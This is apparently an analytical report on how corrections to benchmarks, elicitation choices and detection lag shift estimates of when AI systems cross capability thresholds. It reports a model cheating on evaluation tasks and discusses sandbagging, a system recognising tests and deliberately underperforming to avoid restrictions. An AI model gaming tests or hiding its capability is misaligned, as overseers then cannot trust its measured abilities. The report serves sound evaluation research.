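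According to METR's note on its modelling assumptions, the correction lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, which METR had put at about 14 hours 30 minutes in February, fell by 17% to 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon rose slightly, from 63 to about 70 minutes, because a steeper curve stays high for longer before it drops. A developer with a threshold for reliable performance would therefore have had to raise its estimate even though the headline figure fell.

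### How far one system can move

After finding one mistake, METR checked how much other modelling choices affect the results. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours and the right-hand side of Opus 4.6's curve depends heavily on assumptions.

Leaving out public tasks had the largest effect. About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so developers could in principle have trained on those tasks. For most systems, using only the private tasks moves the 50% horizon up or down by 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, five public tasks in AI research engineering. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5.

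Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. If so, neither figure is wrong, and including a few tasks that suit the model raises the estimate by nearly five hours.

METR also tried about ten other ways of drawing the success curve, such as allowing for occasional failures on very easy tasks. The reasonable alternatives give estimates that differ by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and 2 for its 80% horizon. Across recent systems, these alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

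To compare the curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each system's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for all systems predicted best, so estimating a separate slope for each system seems to add more noise than information. From METR's figures, the estimate for Opus 4.6 with this curve is about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published value.

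Nobody knows exactly how long the tasks take people, either. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, so systems that pass them get too much credit. Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowers recent horizon estimates by 10–15%.

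METR also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". This method adds extra noise to the task lengths, refits the curve to see how much the horizon changes, and then extrapolates back to estimate the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, METR's results imply that doubling the noise in the data lengthens the horizon by about 57% on average. Removing the existing noise should therefore divide the horizon by 1.57, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes. But individual simulations ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. Overall, METR guesses that frontier horizons should be cut by about 30% to correct for noise, but it can't rule out any cut from 0% to 60%.

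These reductions can add up. With only private tasks and the noise correction, METR's standard curve gives 5 hours 20 minutes, 55% below the published figure. That is close to the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR's checks mostly lowered the 50% horizon, but METR did not test one correction that should raise it. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and ignores those who failed. If one person finishes in four hours and three give up, it counts as a four-hour task, although most people would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If the effects of this correction and the SIMEX correction multiplied, Opus 4.6's horizon would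 be only 6–18% below its published value.

The reanalysis also considered whether METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow as a group. If the group's speed were off by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3.

METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its intervals show how much the horizon changes when METR randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts, and they often extend a factor of two in both directions. They are probably too narrow, because they leave out uncertainty about task lengths and the shape of the curve. When ErnestScribbler included uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, the intervals widened by 14%.

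### When the system cheats

How METR scores cheating affects its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than any of these choices. The estimate is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the system cheated. Those runs presumably count as failures in the lowest figure, and they count as successes in the highest.

METR usually uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and then several people decide whether to rescore them. This works well when cheating is rare. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Two of the three values for Sol, 71 and 270 hours, are far above that limit. They are better read as evidence that the test can't set an upper bound on the system's capability than as estimates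 of it.

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a system's capability, so it is not necessarily the cautious choice for a safety threshold. A system that exploits a scoring error might also have been able to do the task properly. If it cheated because it could not do the task, counting the cheating as success overestimates its capability. Rerunning the task after closing the loophole would help to distinguish the two cases.

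### When minutes do not match difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve that they estimated from the data:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the probability that system $j$ succeeds at a task that takes people time $t$, $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. All systems share the same $f$, which is a *spline*, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and never falls as $t$ increases. METR had tried a separate spline for each system, but this did not improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian's second model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and lets tasks from the same family be easier or harder together.

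The estimated curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In this range, a small change in a system's success rate can change its horizon a lot. This may help explain why the estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes when METR changed its tasks.

To test their models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models did better on all 12 than a logistic curve with a shared slope, which did better than METR's published method on 11. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

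The new estimates also differ most from METR's for those systems, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the fitted curves nearly coincide. The revision therefore matters more for the history of AI progress than for judging whether a current system has crossed a threshold.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability estimates $\alpha_j$, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's figures may therefore measure ability well even where they misstate how long a task each system can complete, so an evaluator could keep using them to compare systems. Applying a threshold such as "tasks that take a person 10 minutes" would require the revised figures.

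The same problem could return at the top of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may stop rising steadily with human time beyond the current 30-hour limit, and METR has since started to go beyond it. METR's latest capability evaluations, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. If some long tasks are hard because they require judgement rather than because they take a long time, human time will predict success less well.

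### Corrections to the Epoch index and FrontierMath

Revisions to the Epoch Capabilities Index look small by comparison. At 14 points a year, the 0.9-point fall for Gemini 3 Pro corresponds to 24 days of progress, and a 0.4-point rise for OpenAI's o1 to 10 days. Scores are presumably stable partly because Epoch AI seems to hold those of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed. If new data made GPT-5 look stronger, its score would stay the same and other systems' scores would change instead.

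FrontierMath needed a much larger correction. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

Errors like these distort high scores more than low ones. Suppose that 7 of 50 problems have wrong answer keys and that a strong system solves 42 of the other 43. It scores 84% on the flawed test and 98% on the corrected one. With the slope of about 0.2 per index point from the earlier FrontierMath example, the two scores differ by about 10 index points, or nine months of progress. A weak system that solves only 2 problems moves from 4.0% to 4.7%, less than one index point. These differences assume that the analyst reads both scores off the same curve, and refitting the benchmark's difficulty would reduce them.

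Errors in a test's answer key can have little effect for a year, then a large effect once systems come close to saturating the test, which may also be when they approach a capability threshold.

### What a revision does to a crossing date

If the horizon doubles every $D$ days and a correction changes all horizons by the same factor, the date of a future crossing moves by

$$\Delta t = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{old}}}{h_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

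A positive result means the crossing comes later. With METR's 131-day doubling time, a 20% cut in the horizons delays the crossing by $131 \times \log_2(1/0.8) = 42$ days, and a 40% cut delays it by 97 days. Halving the horizons delays it by one doubling time, 131 days. The table applies this formula to the revisions and sensitivity tests above, except for the Epoch index, where it uses a rate of 14 points a year.

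| What changed | Direction | Size | Effect on a crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task suite, recent systems (METR) | Up | 7% to 55% | 13 to 83 days earlier |
| New task suite, two GPT-4 versions (METR) | Down | 35% and 57% | 81 and 160 days later |
| Correction of the curve fit, recent systems (METR) | Down | Up to 20% | Up to 42 days later |
| Private tasks only, Opus 4.6 (METR) | Down | 40% | 97 days later |
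| Other success curves, recent systems (METR) | Mostly down | Up to 35% | Up to 81 days later |
| Noise in task lengths, frontier systems (METR) | Down | About 30%, possibly 0% to 60% | About 67 days later, possibly 0 to 173 |
| Failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | Up | 28% to 47% | 47 to 73 days earlier |
| Different sample of tasks (METR) | Either | Often a factor of 2 | 131 days either way |
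| Scoring of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol (METR) | Either | 11.3 to over 270 hours | About 600 days between the extremes |
| Flexible difficulty curve (Nguyen and Fithian) | Varies | Largest for horizons of 2 to 15 minutes | Little for the strongest systems |
| Epoch index, Gemini 3 Pro and o1 (Epoch AI) | Down and up | 0.9 and 0.4 points | 24 days later and 10 days earlier |
| FrontierMath errors (Epoch AI) | Depends on the score | 42% of problems | Largest near saturation |

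Most of these effects amount to a few weeks or months. Published forecasts for advanced AI differ by much more than that, but an effect of this size is large compared with the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

The conversion is only approximate, because most corrections don't change all horizons equally. Suppose a correction lowers the newest system's horizon by 20% but doesn't change the horizon of a system from two years earlier. The estimated doubling time then rises from 131 to 139 days, and the trend reaches a threshold three doublings above the newest system's old horizon 69 days later than before the correction. If both horizons had fallen by 20%, the delay would have been 42 days.

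Capability also rises in steps, with each release. If the threshold had been 13 hours, Opus 4.6 would have been above it in February and below it after the March correction. The crossing date would then have moved to the release of the next system that passed 13 hours, whether that came a week or half a year later. If a developer had instead defined its threshold as "as capable as Opus 4.6", the correction would have lowered both the threshold and the estimate, and the date would have stayed roughly the same.

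### Why the growth rate matters more for distant thresholds

An error in the level shifts the expected crossing date by the same number of days however far away the threshold is, but the shift from an error in the doubling time $D$ grows with the distance, because a threshold $n$ doublings away takes $nD$ days to reach.

METR's estimates of the doubling time $D$ vary a lot. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, put it at 207 days, or about seven months. Time Horizon 1.1 later gave figures of 131 and 89 days. Suppose the best system has a horizon of 12 hours and the threshold is 384 hours, which is about ten weeks of full-time work and five doublings away. AI systems would then reach the threshold in 1,035 days if $D$ is 207 days, 655 days if it is 131, and 445 days if it is 89. Halving the estimate of the current horizon would add only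 one doubling time to any of these.

However, METR's three doubling times cover different periods: 207 days is for 2019 to early 2025, 131 days is for 2023 onward, and 89 days is for 2024 onward. They are not successive corrections of the same estimate. With the old suite, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortened the doubling time from 196 to 109 days, and switching to the new suite shortened it further to 89. A forecaster who moves from 207 to 89 days is therefore mostly assuming that the recent acceleration will last, and only partly accepting better measurements.

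The revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, a difference of 34 days per doubling. For a threshold one doubling away, a 20% error in the estimated capability level shifts the crossing date by slightly more than this. For thresholds two or more doublings away, the revised rate matters more, and at five doublings it brings the crossing forward by 170 days. Sampling error has a similar effect. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days, which puts a crossing five doublings away 535 to 805 days from now. Both of the newer doubling times also predate the March correction, which should lengthen them slightly because it lowered the estimates for the strongest systems.

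Errors in human completion times seem to affect the growth rate of time horizons less than their level. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If METR did, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the easy ones, and the estimated growth rate would be too low.

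When the threshold is a growth rate, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a revised rate changes the answer immediately because there is no extrapolation over which an error could build up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported that progress on its own index of benchmarks had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025, which is part of the baseline, may have been unusually slow. If normal growth were 10% faster than the baseline, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.7 with the same recent data.

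## How much do estimates rise when elicitation improves?

The corrections to METR's horizons and the Epoch index changed the tests or the statistics and left the systems' answers mostly the same. Better elicitation changes the answers, and in experiments on models with fixed weights it has raised scores by 0 to 80 percentage points. The largest gains seem to come from removing a handicap in the original set-up rather than from any special technique.

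### Prompts and feedback

Asking a model to think step by step before answering was an early way to raise scores through the prompt alone. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that on many benchmarks this raised performance as much as training the model with more than nine times the computing power. Reasoning models now do this unprompted, so their ordinary scores probably already include most of the gain.

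A newer experiment changed only the message that a model receives after it submits an answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. The message either confirmed only that the answer had been saved or indicated whether it was correct. The reported gains imply that models got about 24% right on the first submission in both conditions. Further submissions raised this to about 33% without feedback on correctness and 50% with it. The scoring was generous, because a question counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later changed its answer. Feedback also helped significantly on a software benchmark, but not on the other three benchmarks in the comparison.

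### Tools and scaffolds

Some tasks are almost impossible for models without tools. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, includes a family of questions on which models answering from memory scored near zero. Their accuracy rose to about two-thirds when they could search a fixed collection of earlier evidence.

The scaffold, or harness, can matter as much, even when it adds no new information. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goal a system has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

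The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. On the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it uses *compaction*, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fairest comparison is between scores in the same row:

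| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, the choice of harness changes the score by 36 points. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness and kept raising the reasoning effort would have seen the score level off in the low sixties, and might have mistaken that for the model's limit. The table also shows that the gains from harness and reasoning effort don't simply add up. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about 3 on the Provider Adapter, where the model has little left to gain.

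ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. The Standard harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter result is closer to the $\theta$ that matters for a threshold, because ordinary users can have these features too. The features also reduced the cost of the run at maximum effort from $26,098 to $17,332.

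OpenAI had already found the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support its explanation.

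Press coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own reporting did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so about 37 of the 92 percentage points between the two figures came from the change of harness.

CORE-Bench asks AI systems to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, reports that it scored 78% with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The benchmark's maintainers then found that their grading had rejected valid answers on eight tasks, and that a ninth had become impossible because its data had gone offline. Correcting these problems raised the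 score to 95%. Only the 36 points from the change of scaffold are an elicitation gain, since the other 17 came from correcting the grading.

The new scaffold did not help every model, as the scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard show:

| Model | Released | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
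| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

Opus 4.1 scores higher than its successor Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, but far lower with Claude Code. The percentages imply that the benchmark has 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1 solved four fewer with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, a difference that could be luck. The maintainers don't know why Opus 4.5 gained so much from the switch to Claude Code. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models and hindered strong ones.

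Claude Code made no visible difference on METR's tasks. METR (2026) compared it with METR's default scaffold for Opus 4.5, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resampled datasets, about what chance would produce. For GPT-5, OpenAI's coding tool Codex beat the default scaffold in only 14.5%. The default scaffold was presumably already good enough for these tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found small differences of 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds for the same model, most of them indistinguishable from zero. However, the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. If an evaluator caps the number of tokens, a scaffold that uses more of them could therefore lower the score.

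### Computing budget

Evaluators usually cap how many tokens a system may use on each task. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the company Irregular, raised the cap to 50 million tokens on a set of private hacking tasks. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the cap rose from 10 to 50 million. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the cap, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

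UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, expresses the effect of larger token budgets as time horizons. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the strongest systems, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. By comparison, switching to the new task suite raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

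The effect is so large partly because systems need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong system's horizon. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no system finished with a budget under 30 million tokens.

Larger budgets help much less on some other benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the score rises when the budget goes from the upper end of the usual range to a higher cap:

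| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Higher cap | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Budgets may still matter in software despite the small gains, since the usual budgets there are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. The study's explanation is that extra computing power helps when a system can use it to search, revise or check its work. A system can test its code by running it, but it can't observe how a patient responds to its advice.

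On the cyber tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at the highest budget, so they are only lower bounds. Larger token budgets may not reveal an upper bound. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four systems kept improving on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although with diminishing returns at large budgets. An evaluator may therefore have to pick a budget that matches what an attacker could spend instead of waiting for the score to stop rising.

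### Number of attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a system has a 5% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, it has about a 40% chance of solving a given task at least once in ten attempts. But if the 5% is an average over tasks that the system either always or never solves, it still solves only 5% of them after ten attempts. Real results lie between these two cases, so evaluators have to measure the gain from extra attempts.

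Ten attempts normally use ten times as much computing power as one. To test the effect of more attempts without a larger budget, McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten shorter attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. Compared with a single long attempt, this raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench. The FrontierMath score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, because each attempt needs a lot of computing power to make progress. This scoring method assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A hacker can often tell whether an exploit worked, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one is right.

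### Further training

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing power but could not build such a model from scratch.

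In biology, the training made a large difference. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the specially trained version exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from adding a web browser that the model had learned to use better. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

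The same approach achieved little in hacking. The model had not been refusing these tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful runs, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that solving 75% of the challenges would take 367 attempts at each.

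OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach the company's "High" level in either field (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). However, the study probably did not find the model's maximum capability, because its training datasets were small, its scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not add back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

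### What earlier studies found

A gain of ten points means more on some benchmarks than on others. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with compute $C'$ performs without it. The *compute-equivalent gain* is then

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

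For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, did better on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics than GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. If developers increased training compute fourfold every year, a gain of 5 would equal the progress from $\ln 5/\ln 4 = 1.16$ years, or about 14 months, of compute growth alone.

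These estimates come from other researchers' published results, and many are only lower bounds. They also apply to particular benchmarks, and researchers presumably report the benchmarks on which their technique works. The same technique can produce a gain in the thousands on instruction following and none on many language tasks. Davidson and colleagues left open how the gains change as models get larger.

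METR (2024) ran experiments with AI agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 improved the agents' success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts and tools added less, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggested that outsiders would struggle to get much better performance from a model after its developer had trained it well.

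The gpt-oss results in hacking fit that conclusion, but the later results on budgets and scaffolds don't, probably because older agents could not make good use of more time. AISI notes that many got stuck early because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, frontier models have been able to productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in cyber tasks.

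### How often papers describe their elicitation

An analyst can correct a score for weak elicitation only if the source describes the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Of the full texts about reasoning models, only 21.2% state whether reasoning was switched on, and only 2.2% of abstracts do. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with only reasoning effort varied.

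Only 18.4% of full texts give the date of the evaluation, so it is hard to say how outdated the tested models were. The audit's main estimate, which fills in missing dates, is that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best available one on Epoch AI's index, or nine months of progress at 14 points a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or three months. Researchers who report dates may also choose better models, so the difference doesn't prove that the filled-in dates are wrong.

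Gringras and Salahshoor also calculate that if nine aspects of a test each reduced performance to 90% of its potential, only 39% would remain. They note that this treats the losses as independent. The losses were far from independent in the ARC-AGI-3 results, where reasoning effort barely mattered once Astra could remember its earlier reasoning.

### Does better elicitation change the level or the trend?

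If better elicitation adds the same gain $G$ to every system's capability estimate, it raises the level of the trend without changing its growth rate. With growth of $d$ points a year, the crossing date becomes $G/d$ years earlier. For example, a gain of 4 index points at 15 points a year makes it 97 days earlier.

If stronger systems gain more, the trend also gets steeper. Let $m$ be the newest system's level under standard elicitation and $G$ its gain, and suppose the gain grows by $c$ for every point of standard growth. The time until the crossing is then

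$$t = \frac{\tau - m - G}{(1+c)\,d}$$

Suppose the threshold is 15 points above $m$. The crossing is 365 days away under standard elicitation, 268 days away with a constant gain of 4 points, and 223 days away with a growing gain ($c = 0.2$). If the threshold is instead 45 points above $m$, the constant gain still brings the crossing forward by 97 days, but the growing gain brings it forward by 264.

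The evidence suggests that newer models gain more from larger computing budgets. The trend AISI fitted to the cyber horizons of frontier models from the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI used the same larger budget for older and newer models, so the steeper trend doesn't come from giving only the newest ones more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models stopped improving early as budgets grew, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

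For a nearby threshold, the higher starting level shortens the forecast more than the steeper trend does. AISI had estimated that the 80% cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months under the cap of 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, the horizon would take 19 months to go from 2 hours to a threshold of 32 hours. Starting from 14 hours instead reduces this to 5.6 months, and making the trend 60% steeper as well reduces it to 3.5. This is only a rough illustration, because the 4.7 months and the 60% cover different periods.

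Additional attempts have the opposite effect on the trend. On all five of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from dividing the budget among ten attempts, perhaps partly because they already solve more tasks in a single attempt and have less room to improve. Having less room to improve can't explain why three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, but that comparison used only twelve problems.

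The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. In the CORE-Bench comparison, Opus 4.5, the newest of the four models, gained the most. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra gained more from better memory than Sol did (36 points versus 25, on different sets of games). When METR compared scaffolds, it found no significant gain for either model.

Capability in cyber tasks is therefore probably growing faster than tests with small fixed budgets suggest. This is less certain in other fields, particularly biology, where a system has fewer chances to check its own work. The 60% is also an average over one suite of narrow tasks. Depending on the suite, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

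### Why a low score is weak evidence

All of these methods depend on the system trying to succeed. More tokens or a better scaffold wouldn't help if the system is sandbagging, for example because it recognises the test and has learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to be above or below the threshold. A system below it gets a low score 95% of the time, and a system above it gets one 5% of the time if it tries. A low score then reduces the probability that the system is above the threshold from 50% to 5%. But if there is a 20% chance that a system above the threshold would hold back, a low score reduces the probability only to 20%. A high score still raises it to 94%, compared with 95% if no system held back.

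Repeating the test doesn't help much if the system holds back every time. In this example, a second low score lowers the probability only from 20% to 18%. If we were certain the system was trying, the probability would have fallen below 1%. The problem may get worse near a threshold, because more capable systems are probably better at recognising tests.

Further training can remove refusals, as it did for gpt-oss, and training that rewards success might also stop a system from deliberately underperforming. Success is harder to check in the second case because deliberate failure can look exactly like a lack of ability, while a refusal is visible in the transcript.

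### Whose elicitation is realistic?

Critics of strong elicitation can reply that no real user has an oracle to check answers or a team of OpenAI researchers to retrain the model, so a score obtained with such help overstates the present risk. METR (2024) partly accepts this in the example guidelines it published alongside its experiments. The guidelines target the capability that is accessible with "plausible amounts" of further enhancement rather than the highest achievable score.

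This reply is more convincing against some methods than others. It works against making hundreds of attempts on a live network, where failed attacks would alert the defenders, although Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts when searching public code for weaknesses. It also works against using feedback from an answer key in fields where attackers can't check results themselves.

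The objection that an ordinary attacker couldn't match the evaluators' elicitation is much less convincing when applied to large computing budgets. AISI's runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so for cyber tasks, testing with a small budget understates what an ordinary attacker can do. The memory features that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 saved money. A method that is too expensive today may also become affordable while the model is still in use, because the cost per token is falling and developers can't withdraw published weights once others have copied them.

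## How late is a crossing noticed, and how do developers allow for that?

Weak elicitation and sandbagging both make a system look less capable than it is, so tests tend to reveal a crossing after it has happened. Nobody can measure this detection lag directly, because the date of the crossing is hidden. Two models from Teesside University show how long the lag could be under explicit assumptions.

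### The highest level that any test detects

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han arrange tests along a single scale of danger. Each test can show that a system has reached a certain level, and the evaluators' estimate $\hat y$ is the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels above the system's true level $\theta$ always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

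How well the tests cover a level $u$ depends on their *sensitivity* $r(u)$. Over a short stretch of the scale of length $du$, the tests detect the system's ability with probability $r(u)\,du$ and miss it with probability $1 - r(u)\,du$. The estimate is at most $\hat y$ only if the tests miss on every stretch between $\hat y$ and $\theta$. Multiplying all those chances of a miss gives

$$F(\hat y) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat y}^{\theta} r(u)\,du\right)$$

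If the sensitivity is the same everywhere, the estimate is on average $1/r$ too low, and the probability of detecting a system that is $x$ points past the threshold is

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - e^{-rx}$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.5 per point on a scale like that of the Epoch index. The estimate is then about 2 points too low on average, and the tests detect a system 3 points past the threshold 78% of the time. If capability grows by 15 points a year, the chance of detection reaches 50% about 34 days after the crossing, at 1.4 points past the threshold, and 90% after about 112 days, at 4.6 points. The 0.5 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the sensitivity of a real set of tests. Doubling it would halve these lags.

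In the main version of the model, repeating a test on the same system gives the same result, so a missed crossing goes unnoticed until a more capable system brings new tests into range. For a developer that trains a new system every quarter, any delay is therefore a whole number of quarters. If the first system to cross is 1 point past the threshold, the tests catch it 39% of the time. The next system is 3.75 points further on, and by then the tests have caught the crossing 91% of the time.

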